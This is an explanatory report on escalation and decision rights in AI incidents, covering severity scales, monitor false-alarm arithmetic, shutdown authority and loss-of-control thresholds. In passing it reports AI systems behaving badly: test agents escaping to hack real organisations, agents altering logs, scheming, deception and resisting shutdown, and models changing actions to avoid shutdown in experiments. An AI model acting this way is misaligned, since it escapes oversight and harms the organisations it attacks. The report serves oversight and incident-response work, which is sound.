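# Tiered escalation in AI incidents: who can roll back, shut down, investigate and supervise an AI system

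## What an escalation structure is and why AI systems need one

An escalation structure is a set of rules, written in advance, for passing a problem to people with more authority as it becomes more serious or harder to understand. The rules specify who is told first, what that person may do alone, and when they must hand the decision to someone else.

An incident triggers the escalation structure. In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits its operator set, and which needs a response outside routine work. An incident could be a chatbot feeding a user's delusions, or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser) breaking into a stranger's server. Responses range from a small restriction, through rollback (replacing the running version of a model or its settings with an earlier one), to shutdown,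 which stops the model or its agents altogether. The larger responses cost money and hurt customers who did nothing wrong, and the people who first notice a problem seldom have the authority to accept those consequences for the company.

### One alert, followed upward

Suppose an AI company leaves an agent working overnight on a test of its hacking skills. At 2 a.m. a monitor reports that the agent has opened a connection to a computer outside the test network.

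The alert reaches the on-call engineer, who has to work out whether it is real and whether to declare an incident. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, recommends declaring one if the problem needs a second team, is visible to customers, or remains unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis. Any one of these is enough. She can act before she knows the cause. Google's *Incident Response*, from a follow-up volume, recommends "generic mitigations", blunt measures such as undoing a recent release, which limit the damage while others look for the cause. Here, that means cutting the agent's network access. She then passes on what the monitor showed and what she has already done.

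Her account goes to an incident commander, the one person who directs the response, whatever their usual rank. The handbook uses an invented outage to show why the role is needed. Mary, the engineer on call, is struggling with a failing service while vice presidents keep asking her when it will be fixed. A colleague who wants to help makes a change without telling her, and it knocks out the last working servers. In a second version of the story, Mary asks someone else to take command and goes back to working on the fault. The commander is responsible for every job she has not delegated. She usually appoints one lead for the technical work, whose team alone may alter the system, and another to keep everyone informed. In the overnight test, the commander decides whom to wake and whether to pause only this agent or every agent in the test. She sends regular summaries to her superiors and refers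 to them any decision too serious for her to make alone.

Safety and security leads decide what kind of event this is. If an outsider planted instructions that the agent obeyed, the company is under attack and the security team looks for the attacker. If nobody told the agent to leave the test network, the model itself is suspect, and so is every other job that runs on it. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, addresses its material on AI incident response to specialist response units, chief AI officers and chief information security officers. The leads pass on a recommendation and a severity level, which determines who must be told about the incident and how quickly.

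Executives make the disruptive decisions. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that leaders may hold the authority over high-impact measures such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services. For the overnight agent, the executives would decide whether to withdraw the model everywhere and when to bring it back. The board oversees the executives, so if the chief executive wants to keep a profitable model running against the safety lead's advice, the disagreement should go to the board.

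An outside investigator checks whether the company's account is right and whether its fix works. The contract determines how much the investigator may do, and Nelson and colleagues want it to state whether a hired firm can act on its own, for instance by deactivating a service immediately. Findings go to the company and sometimes to a government. Officials there decide whether to warn other firms, whether anyone broke the law and, where a statute allows it, whether to issue a stop order, a legally binding instruction to restrict or shut down the system. The incident is then reported up a second chain, within the government. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave its own staff about what senior officials need to know of major risks.

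Real incidents rarely climb so neatly. The first warning may come from a victim. And one company often trains the model while a second builds a product on it and a third uses the product, so that three separate chains have to meet somewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, puts the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users on its list of future work. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

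### Where the model comes from

The role of incident commander comes from firefighting. Google dates the Incident Command System to 1968, but the southern Californian programme that developed it followed the wildfires of 1970, which burned for days across several jurisdictions. Each fire service arrived with its own chief and its own way of working. The programme created a standard temporary hierarchy that people from any agency could join, with roles that everyone knew beforehand and a size that could grow or shrink with the fire. American authorities now use it for all kinds of emergencies, including chemical spills and shootings.

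Software companies borrowed the system for outages. Brent Chapman, a former Google engineer, was largely responsible for bringing it to Google, where he persuaded senior management to standardise how the company handled incidents, according to his biography in *Incident Command for IT*. In one of Google's own cases, on 22 May 2017, a developer on call noticed that a new release of its voice assistant was fetching certain files 48 times a day instead of once, and he stopped the rollout at 25% of users. The team blamed a different bug and restarted the rollout. By the weekend of 3 June, half of users' requests were failing, but the support team didn't give the problem top priority until that Sunday, and nobody ever declared an incident. In another case, an engineer declared an incident 25 minutes after the first alert, and customers in Europe still could not create new computing clusters for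 6 hours and 40 minutes. Google concludes that managed incidents end sooner, but it picked the cases itself and had no comparison group. The first case does suggest a plausible mechanism, since a correct warning never reached anyone with the authority to keep the rollout stopped.

Cybersecurity added the written policy. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's incident response guides from 1991 through 2004 and 2012 to 2025. In 2012, incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. By 2025, according to Nelson and colleagues, recovery often took weeks or months and involved lawyers, press officers and outside contractors. Their guide therefore asks organisations to specify in writing which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and to give each person the authority their role requires.

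### The October 2026 guidance

US agencies adapted this inheritance to AI in October 2026. The summer before, as Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, recounts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had escaped and hacked real organisations, a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face being the best known. The result was NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the NSA being the National Security Agency. It arranges ten practices in five stages:

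| Stage | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Designs technical controls; readies its staff, with severity scores and drills |
| Detect | Monitors for unexpected activity; checks and protects the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collects and analyses evidence; limits and shuts down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verifies and strengthens containment before agents resume work |
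| Report | Coordinates with affected parties; notifies government; informs the public |

That numbering puts evidence before shutdown, whereas Google tells its engineers to stop the damage first. But the agencies also want companies to build ways to terminate an agent quickly before they are needed, so the two approaches are closer than they look. Cutting an agent's network access stops the harm and keeps the record of what it did, while wiping its machine destroys that record. Johnson reports that, under the guidance, executives should be personally involved in pausing and restarting a project, but only after they have learned the risks.

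AI companies had written least about the later stages. Their frontier safety policies set out how a company will test for and guard against catastrophic risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) compared these policies with the four phases of China's emergency response framework and found that the core of the policies matched two phases, prevention and monitoring.

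The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, Hale (2026) adds that unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards are a particular concern. The practices "may also apply" to deployers, so a chatbot already in public use is not their main focus. NSA (2026) went further in its own statement and urged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices.

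The document's distinction between cybersecurity incidents and control incidents may be its most useful part. A computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI is the source of a control incident. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates security policies or the law. In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, not even an attacker, and those actions compromise the rules or safeguards the operator uses to define the task or keep humans in charge. If hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent, the agencies count the agent's behaviour as instructed and look for the primary cause elsewhere.

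If an agent breaks into another firm's server without being told to, the event is both a control incident for the agent's operator and a cybersecurity incident for the firm. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a robot arm it should have left alone, may cause only a control incident. A control incident need not harm outsiders. The NSA's statement refers to "real-world impacts", but the guidance itself covers actions that affect no external party.

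The same document defines a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An example would be if the overnight agent had found an open route to the internet and not used it. The route would still be open to the next agent, which is reason enough to escalate the report.

Control incidents are only one kind of AI incident. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides from the NIST workshop, separate attacks on AI from harm that AI causes. Such harm includes criminal misuse, hallucination and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The most severe kind of incident is what Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain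 an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic.

Engineers use "sandbox" for an isolated computer system in which they test a model, as Johnson's article does throughout. Regulators use it for a scheme in which an authority lets a firm test or run a new system for a limited time, under agreed conditions and supervision. From here on, "sandbox" means only the regulators' scheme, and "isolated test environment" means the engineers' kind.

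### What makes AI harder than ordinary software

At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon asked on a slide whether AI needs anything beyond existing practice, and Nelson asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance. Existing practice probably suffices if a thief copies a model's files with a stolen password, but it works less well when the model's own behaviour is the problem.

An ordinary bug usually returns when an engineer repeats the steps that caused it. A generative model typically picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same request can produce different results, and the differences accumulate over a long task. NIST, NSA and CISA list this nondeterminism among the considerations that established cybersecurity practice does not cover. Because of it, a clean rerun is a weak reason to close an incident. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000 and runs are independent,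 the chance of 100 clean reruns with nothing repaired is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Getting that chance down to 5% would take roughly 3,000 clean runs. For the same reason, a few quiet hours on the older version after a rollback do not show that the fault is gone.

An AI system can also cause harm while every server is working normally. Two of Google's three questions would probably catch a crash within minutes, but a chatbot that flatters a troubled user answers promptly, returns no errors, and may even please the person it is harming. At the workshop, Saul (2026), who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, told organisations to document in advance how their systems degrade and where a compromise could hide behind "normal" behaviour. One exercise that In-Q-Tel (2026) presented there begins when a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector, after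 someone has used the tool to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. No pager goes off in that scenario, so the chain needs a way for people who are not on call to raise an incident. It also needs triggers (the observable conditions that move an incident up a level) based on what the system does as well as on whether it is running. In-Q-Tel judges that few organisations are prepared for such failures, though it was also promoting its own guidebook on the subject.

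AI agents can also do a lot before people organise a response. In Google's cluster outage, 25 minutes passed between the first alert and the declaration of an incident, and about two hours passed before anyone set up a formal command structure. An agent that takes one step every five seconds would complete 300 steps in those 25 minutes. People also struggle to read everything agents do. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in tests because of the volume of data. Johnson notes that the federal guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. Defenders face the same time pressure when attackers use agents. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported that the agency made this call in December.

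So a company has to make part of the decision before an incident. The agencies recommend a control policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. Saul's version is a decision tree that records what a team can isolate without breaking the service, and the consequences of doing nothing. Automatic stops will sometimes halt harmless work, so a company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept. In the overnight test, software could cut the connection at 2 a.m. without asking anyone. The engineer, the commander and the executives would then decide what else to stop and whether to let the agent start again.

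## How an incident is graded and what moves it up a level

When software cuts the overnight agent's connection at 2 a.m., the engineer must decide whether to leave a note for the morning or wake the chief executive. Companies settle this beforehand with a severity scale. Each level describes a kind of event and states who must be told and by when, so a tired engineer only has to decide which description fits.

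### Building a scale

Most scales start with the harm done and its reach, which are nearly enough to grade a website crash. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies past incidents and scores their harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") across ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and human rights.

Grading an incident that involves an autonomous agent requires more inputs. One is whether the harm can be reversed, since staff can restore deleted files from a backup but can't recall a stolen copy of a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, sort loss of control into three degrees by its severity and persistence. Another input is whether the system evaded oversight. An agent that altered its own logs deserves a higher grade even if it hurt nobody, because graders can no longer trust the record.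 Uncertainty should raise the grade too, since downgrading an incident after an hour usually does less harm than alerting people an hour late.

NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to set severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. They suggest looking at what the agent did without instruction and how far it affected internal or external systems, but they leave the scores themselves to future work. The company in the overnight example would have to write its own. An illustrative version:

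| Level | What people or monitors have observed | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent tried a blocked connection and gave up | The team running the test | Next working day |
| 2 | The agent found an open route to the internet and did not use it | On-call engineer, safety lead | 1 hour |
| 3 | The agent reached an outside computer, or altered its logs | Incident commander, safety and security leads | 15 minutes |
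| 4 | The agent took data from an outside computer, or staff cannot stop it | Chief executive, the affected organisation | 15 minutes |

The incident starts at level 3 because the overnight agent opened a connection to an outside computer. If the security team then finds copied files, the incident moves up to level 4.

Another approach is to add up points. The US scheme for national cyber incidents, as the Cyber Policy Portal describes it, scores an incident in several categories and combines the scores into a weighted average between 0 and 100. That number determines the incident's priority, from white at the bottom to black for an emergency. One alarming fact may have little effect on an average. If five categories are weighted equally, an incident in which an agent has disabled its monitor but done nothing else yet could score 100 on evading oversight and 0 on the rest, for a total of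 20. A company that uses points therefore needs overrides, which are facts that send an incident to the top level whatever the total.

Ordinary software severity scales, which run from "sev-0" for a total outage down to sev-4 or sev-5, are also designed for faults that behave the same way each time they are tested. *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, gives the example of an error that appears 30% of the time, which engineers doing spot checks will grade too low. A million of the affected requests would produce about 300,000 errors. The grade should depend on the measured error rate and the number of people exposed, not on whether an engineer reproduced the fault.

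### Nuclear plants: four classes and a clock

American nuclear plants have a much older scale. NRC's *Emergency Classification*, a page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines four classes of emergency. Plants turn these into observable triggers, and UCS's *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, follows one set of them as a plant loses its electricity:

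| Class | Condition of the plant | Loss-of-power trigger | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety could degrade | Essential circuits lose grid power for over 15 minutes | Staff prepare to respond |
| Alert | Safety has degraded substantially, or could | Only one backup source remains | Emergency staff stand ready; outside authorities get current information |
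| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | The last backup fails | Response centres open; monitoring teams go out; evacuation staff take their posts |
| General Emergency | Serious core damage has happened or is imminent | All power stays off for a prolonged period | Predetermined measures to protect the public begin |

According to NRC's *Emergency Action Levels*, a 2012 training manual, the plant has 15 minutes from the control room's first indications of an event to classify and declare it, and another 15 to notify the state and county. The plant must tell the NRC as soon as possible and within an hour of the declaration. The shift manager, who is already in the control room, makes the first declaration. Larger emergency centres take over declarations once they are fully staffed.

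eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a federal rule, requires a plant to keep reporting after its first call. The plant must immediately report any change of emergency class and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", so uncertainty is itself reportable. Events below the emergency classes must be reported within one, four or eight hours. The eight-hour deadline covers a major loss of the ability to assess an emergency, such as the failure of a significant share of the control room's indicators. An AI company could use almost the same wording for a failed monitor.

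Judging by its design, the scheme works because the shift manager reads instruments and looks up the level in a table, and doesn't have to predict how many people will get hurt. Trainees practise this in a simulator. Many triggers also come well before any harm. A credible threat against the site is an Unusual Event, a large aircraft on its way to attack and less than 30 minutes out is an Alert, and an armed attack inside the protected area is a Site Area Emergency.

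The manual requires a General Emergency declaration if attackers hold equipment and staff therefore cannot maintain the plant's safety functions. Losing the control room may not be enough, because staff may still be able to run that equipment from somewhere else. The manual thus defines loss of control by what staff can still do. AI developers have no agreed list of safety functions for such a definition, and no measurement equivalent to the voltage reading. They also have no counterpart to the state and county officials who have the authority and prepared plans to act on a plant's call.

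### Stock markets: a halt that nobody decides

US stock exchanges halt trading at fixed thresholds, so no shift manager has to decide whether investors are panicking or have good reason to sell. If the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the session. In March 2020, the 7% rule stopped the market on four days.

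That is possible because everyone can see the index and nobody can dispute its value. The response is also the same each time and easy to undo, since an unnecessary halt delays trading by only fifteen minutes.

Withdrawing an AI model from all its customers is very different from halting trading, because no single number shows how badly a model is behaving and customers may depend on it for work that can't wait. Some smaller decisions are more like a trading halt. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting agents to a list of approved network addresses where possible. Identifying a connection to an address off the list takes no judgment, so software can cut it in milliseconds, and someone can restore it if it was harmless. The decision is harder when the signal is a monitor's assessment that an agent is acting suspiciously.

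### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a company's customers start a million agent runs a day, 10 of which involve a real incident. The monitor catches 90% of real incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs.

- Real incidents flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Harmless runs flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 1,009 alerts arrive each day, and 9 of them, or one in 112, are real. The share is this low because harmless runs are so common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than real ones, not because the monitor is especially bad. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless run in 111,000.

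If a person spent five minutes on each alert, the day's alerts would take 84 hours, or more than ten shifts. The company also cannot escalate a thousand alerts a day to an executive. Ignoring the alerts would mean ignoring all nine real incidents, so the company needs levels, with minor responses to weak evidence and major ones reserved for strong evidence.

Given the same numbers, a first response has to cause little disruption. If software pauses every flagged run, it makes 1,009 pauses and may stop 9 incidents. That is worth doing if stopping an average incident prevents more than 112 times the harm a pause causes. A pause of a few minutes in a coding task probably meets that threshold, but shutting down the whole service almost never would.

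A second check can then decide which alerts reach a person. If it passes on 90% of the real incidents and 2% of the false alarms, staff see about 8 real incidents and 20 false ones, which one or two people can handle. But it also misses a real incident, raising the total missed from one a day to roughly two. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and the same trick may well fool two monitors built on the same model. The company should keep the rejected alerts at the lowest level instead of deleting them, because forty weak alerts that all involve the same outside address should be graded much higher than any one of them.

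### No agreed threshold for loss of control

At the top of the scale, somebody has to decide that an incident has become an emergency. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found that companies' safety frameworks handled escalation inconsistently. This was partly because experts had not agreed which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best to watch, which makes it hard to set a trigger for the early stages.

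Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposed a scale the following February. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven warning behaviours:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- deception
- manipulation of vulnerable people or of the system's operators
- resisting shutdown or replacement
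- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in situations unlike those in training
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

At level 0, nobody has observed any of the behaviours. At level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2 there are isolated cases in real use. Level 3 applies when there is a consistent pattern across deployments or two of the behaviours appear together. Level 4 applies when incidents are widespread, a single case involves three or more behaviours, or there is strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

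Like Britain's terrorism threat levels, on which it is partly modelled, the scale describes the general state of danger. It gives an on-call engineer little help, because it doesn't say who should be notified at each level or by when. The escapes that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 are also hard to place on it. Those models were being tested, which points to level 1, but they hacked real organisations, and measurable harm belongs to level 4. The scale seems to be based on the assumption that dangerous behaviour will spread from the laboratory into products before it hurts anyone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that systems may already be in use at scale by level 4, and that people may then have too little time to contain them.

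A fixed threshold is also weaker if the system can work out where it lies, because an AI system, unlike a share index, may then change its behaviour to avoid crossing it. The same report cites experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which models withheld or changed actions that they inferred would lead to a shutdown or a lower score. Companies would be wise to keep some triggers out of the material their models can read, and to include a few that depend on physical facts such as network traffic.

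The gap RAND identified remained in late 2026. The October guidance postponed its severity scores, and in November NIST listed an update of its incident response guidelines as future work. Meanwhile, a developer could use the nuclear approach and define an emergency by what its staff can no longer do. If they could not stop the agent, or could not account for every copy of it, the incident would go to the top level. Staff could apply this definition without determining what the model was trying to achieve.

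### Eight criteria for an international response

Governments have a similar problem when an incident in one country may need help from others. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, set out eight criteria that assessors apply in order:

1. **Causation.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident are the assessors? If it was not, they discard the case.
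2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude the field, as they may for military systems? If so, they discard it.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has an AI helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model? Has the developer lost control? Any of these escalates the case at once.
4. **Pattern.** Does the case share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessors grade them together.
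5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. **Spread.** Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near-miss.** Has a narrowly averted incident revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident receives one of three grades. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Severe harm that spreads across borders is graded "escalate", and a near-miss with wider implications is graded "alert".

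The third criterion provides an override, which a points system lacks. Its precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The argument for acting before anyone has confirmed harm is strongest when there is little time to intervene and no single party can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer may discover that someone has stolen its model's weights, but it won't see what the thief does with them.

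*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied the sequence to ten incidents and graded five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. A cyber-espionage campaign by state-sponsored attackers using Anthropic's Claude Code was escalated immediately. In another incident, researchers found an exposed database on Moltbook, an agent platform, got into it in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like digital keys. This was graded as an alert because it had caused little harm but could have caused a great deal.

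One excluded case is troubling. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged a user's violent conversations, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the first criterion because AI was a possible means of detecting the threat, not a cause of it. Excluding it may be reasonable when deciding whether other countries should get involved, but a company that used the same criteria internally would filter out one of the warnings it most needs to pass on.

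The test is better evidence about missed incidents than about false alarms, because the team picked the ten cases itself and most of them were serious. As the base-rate example shows, a rule that performs well on serious cases can still be unusable when it is applied to thousands of trivial ones. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the same cases differently.

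### Harms with no single event

Gomez and colleagues argue that the AI laws in force in April 2026 mostly judge one incident at a time and wait for confirmed harm, so they miss harm that builds up across a population. At the peak of one episode, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 out of 5, but Gomez and colleagues score the episode as a whole at 4 or 5.

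Grouping related cases, as the fourth criterion does, helps here, and financial regulators already require it. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, firms must combine computer incidents that share a root cause, then compare the total with limits such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

Unlike the Grok episode, psychological harm from chatbots may have no beginning or peak. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, showed signs of serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. Nobody can say whether the harm in any one conversation would have happened without the AI. Gomez and colleagues call such harm a "standing condition", an ongoing harm with no moment at which it becomes an incident. Because it affects many countries all the time, a rule based on spread would be triggered either permanently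 or never.

The paper's own framework does not grade the psychological cases and the deepfakes well. Each scored level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any. The scale did not describe emotional dependence or loss of dignity well, and it had no way to combine scores across categories. The paper still records both as passing the severity criterion after the assessors grouped the cases. That result seems to depend more on the assessors' judgement than on the written rule.

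The proposed remedy is tolerance-based monitoring. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every month and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then decide which changes are reportable, such as a sudden spike, a sustained rise over a defined period, or the crossing of a fixed limit.

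### Testing the remedy

Gomez and colleagues know of no AI framework that works this way, so the approach has no track record, but their cases and some arithmetic show where it would probably succeed.

If xAI had set a tolerance of even 100 deepfakes an hour, it would have caught the surge, which peaked at 67 times that rate. Sudden surges are easier to catch than other incidents when the output can be counted, but only if someone is monitoring the count.

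A change in the ChatGPT figure is harder to detect. An outside auditor who examined a random sample of 100,000 users would expect to find 70 with signs of psychosis or mania, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 8 in either direction. To avoid constant false alarms, the auditor might set the trigger at 95, three standard deviations above the expected number. The true rate would then have to rise by 36%, or about 180,000 more people, for the alarm to have a 50% chance of sounding. OpenAI can screen all of its users and could detect a far smaller change.

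Screening everyone again produces false alarms. The monitor from the earlier example catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If the true rate were 0.07%, it would report 0.16%, and most of the people it flagged would be well. If an update raised its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, the reported figure would rise by 12% with no change in the users. A regulator would have to keep the monitor unchanged, or run the old and new versions side by side, before drawing conclusions from a change of that size.

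Slow growth in harm could also go undetected if the baseline is badly chosen. Suppose a company escalates when harm is 20% above the previous quarter, and harm grows by 5% a quarter. The company would never escalate, even though harm would be 80% higher after three years. This is a current concern because a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which Gomez and colleagues cite, found that the rate of interactions with a severe potential to disempower users rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although these were fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions. A fixed limit, which the proposal allows, would solve the problem.

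An average rate of harm can hide a rise within a small group. If children make up 5% of users and the rate among them doubles, the overall rate rises by only 5%. Gomez and colleagues want severity scores to account for vulnerable groups, and they point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness. Those estimates aren't yet used to grade incidents, but they would be a natural way to set separate tolerances for each group.

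Some harms would not appear in a developer's data. Gomez and Machado found that intelligence agencies and journalists, rather than AI companies, had uncovered the Russian influence campaigns among their cases. Repeated outside audits might fill part of that gap. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found in one audit that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Kremlin network 33% of the time. A regulator could set a limit for such a rate.

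Choosing a baseline is partly a moral decision. The Bank of England has firms set the point at which disruption becomes intolerable, which differs from the usual level of disruption. If regulators took 500,000 people in distress as the baseline, they would be treating that number as acceptable. Gomez and colleagues warn that without common categories, developers will end up setting their own baselines. The companies with nearly all of the early data and the least reason to report it would then also decide how much worse things must get before anyone else is told.

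## Who has authority to act inside a company

The on-call engineer uses an incident's severity level to determine whom to contact. Until someone responds, she may take only the actions allowed by the company's decision rights, the written rules about who may take which action without asking.

### Dividing the decisions

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding when a model already in use proves dangerous, want every developer's response plan to state who holds each decision. The aim is that the company takes drastic measures when it needs them and not otherwise. They leave the division itself to each developer. For the overnight agent, it might look like this:

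| Action | Who may order it | Who may undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one agent's network access or pause one job | Software, or the on-call engineer | Incident commander |
| Pause every agent that runs on the same model | Incident commander | Incident commander and safety lead together |
| Withdraw the model from all customers | Chief executive | Chief executive, with the safety lead's written agreement |
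| Restart over the safety lead's objection | The board's safety committee | The same committee |

The engineer has authority over only a single job because a mistake there wastes one night's work, while withdrawing the model could cut off a hospital. Many useful measures affect more than one job but stop short of withdrawal. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer raises its usage limits, and people use the extra capacity to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. The manager of the security team takes the matter to the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting. The team then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, without having to withdraw the model.

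The table doesn't help if the chief executive can't be reached. O'Brien and colleagues ask developers to set out a chain of command for when the top decision-makers are unavailable. One workable rule is that if the chief executive hasn't answered within 15 minutes, the decision passes automatically to the next person on a list. The last person on the list is the incident commander, who is already awake. If each person answers at night four times out of five, the chance that nobody answers is 20% with one name on the list and less than 1% with three, provided their absences are independent. A deputy needs the absent person's full authority, or she will spend the incident trying to reach him.

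A company also needs a rule for disputes, such as when the safety lead wants to pause every agent and the head of research wants to keep them running to meet a deadline. A sensible default is to pause the agents while they argue and give the next person up a fixed time to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a similar default. When a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so unresolved disagreement among the teams would lead to a pause.

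Anyone who is overruled should write down why they disagreed. In an early-stage proposal, *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) recommends that incident reports preserve disagreement among investigators and record who made the final decision, when, and on what basis.

### Easy to stop, harder to restart

In the table above, undoing a stop takes more authority than ordering one. Ordering a stop takes little authority on Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull an "Andon cord" to trigger a pause. Similarly, Amazon lets customer support staff pull a product from sale after reports of defects.

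O'Brien and colleagues also describe the COVID-19 vaccine trials, which were easier to pause than to restart. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused trials after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was the cause. Either the company or an independent safety board could order a pause. Before a trial could restart, the board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

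Different rules for who can stop a system and who can restart it make sense because customers complain about a needless stop within minutes, while a premature restart may look fine until the harm returns. People also have more time to gather evidence once the system is off.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that company's safety policy, proposes the same arrangement for AI. Four groups would each have a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency, and all four would have to approve a risky deployment. This would catch more real dangers but also halt more harmless projects. To use invented numbers, if each group misses a real danger 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all four will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if each group would wrongly halt 5% of harmless projects, the four together would halt about 19% of them.

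False stops are disruptive even when brief, because customers lose service and long computing jobs may have to start again. Staff may also learn to ignore the alarm if stops are frequent. Real stops are very disruptive too. OpenAI, which paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

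The other risk is sabotage. If many people can stop a service, so can an angry employee or an intruder with a stolen account, and an outsider who learns what triggers an automatic stop can trigger it on purpose. A company can limit the damage by letting only a few people order the most far-reaching stops and by recording who ordered each one. Letting a stop expire after an hour unless someone renews it would be a mistake, because a misbehaving agent or its attacker would only have to wait.

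### When waiting costs more than stopping

Suppose an alert arrives, and the person with the authority to stop the system will take some hours to reach and brief. The engineer can stop it now or wait. Stopping now is better when

p × L × t > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alert is real, L is the harm per hour if it is, t is the delay in hours, and C is the cost of a needless stop. The left side is the harm that waiting can be expected to cause. The right side is the expected cost of stopping for nothing.

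Take an alert with a 5% chance of being real, harm of $2 million an hour, and a needless stop that costs $200,000:

| Wait for a senior decision | Expected harm from waiting | Expected cost of a needless stop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100,000 | $190,000 | Wait |
| 3 hours | $300,000 | $190,000 | Stop now |

The two sides are equal at 1.9 hours. The engineer should stop the system in the second case even though the alert is probably false.

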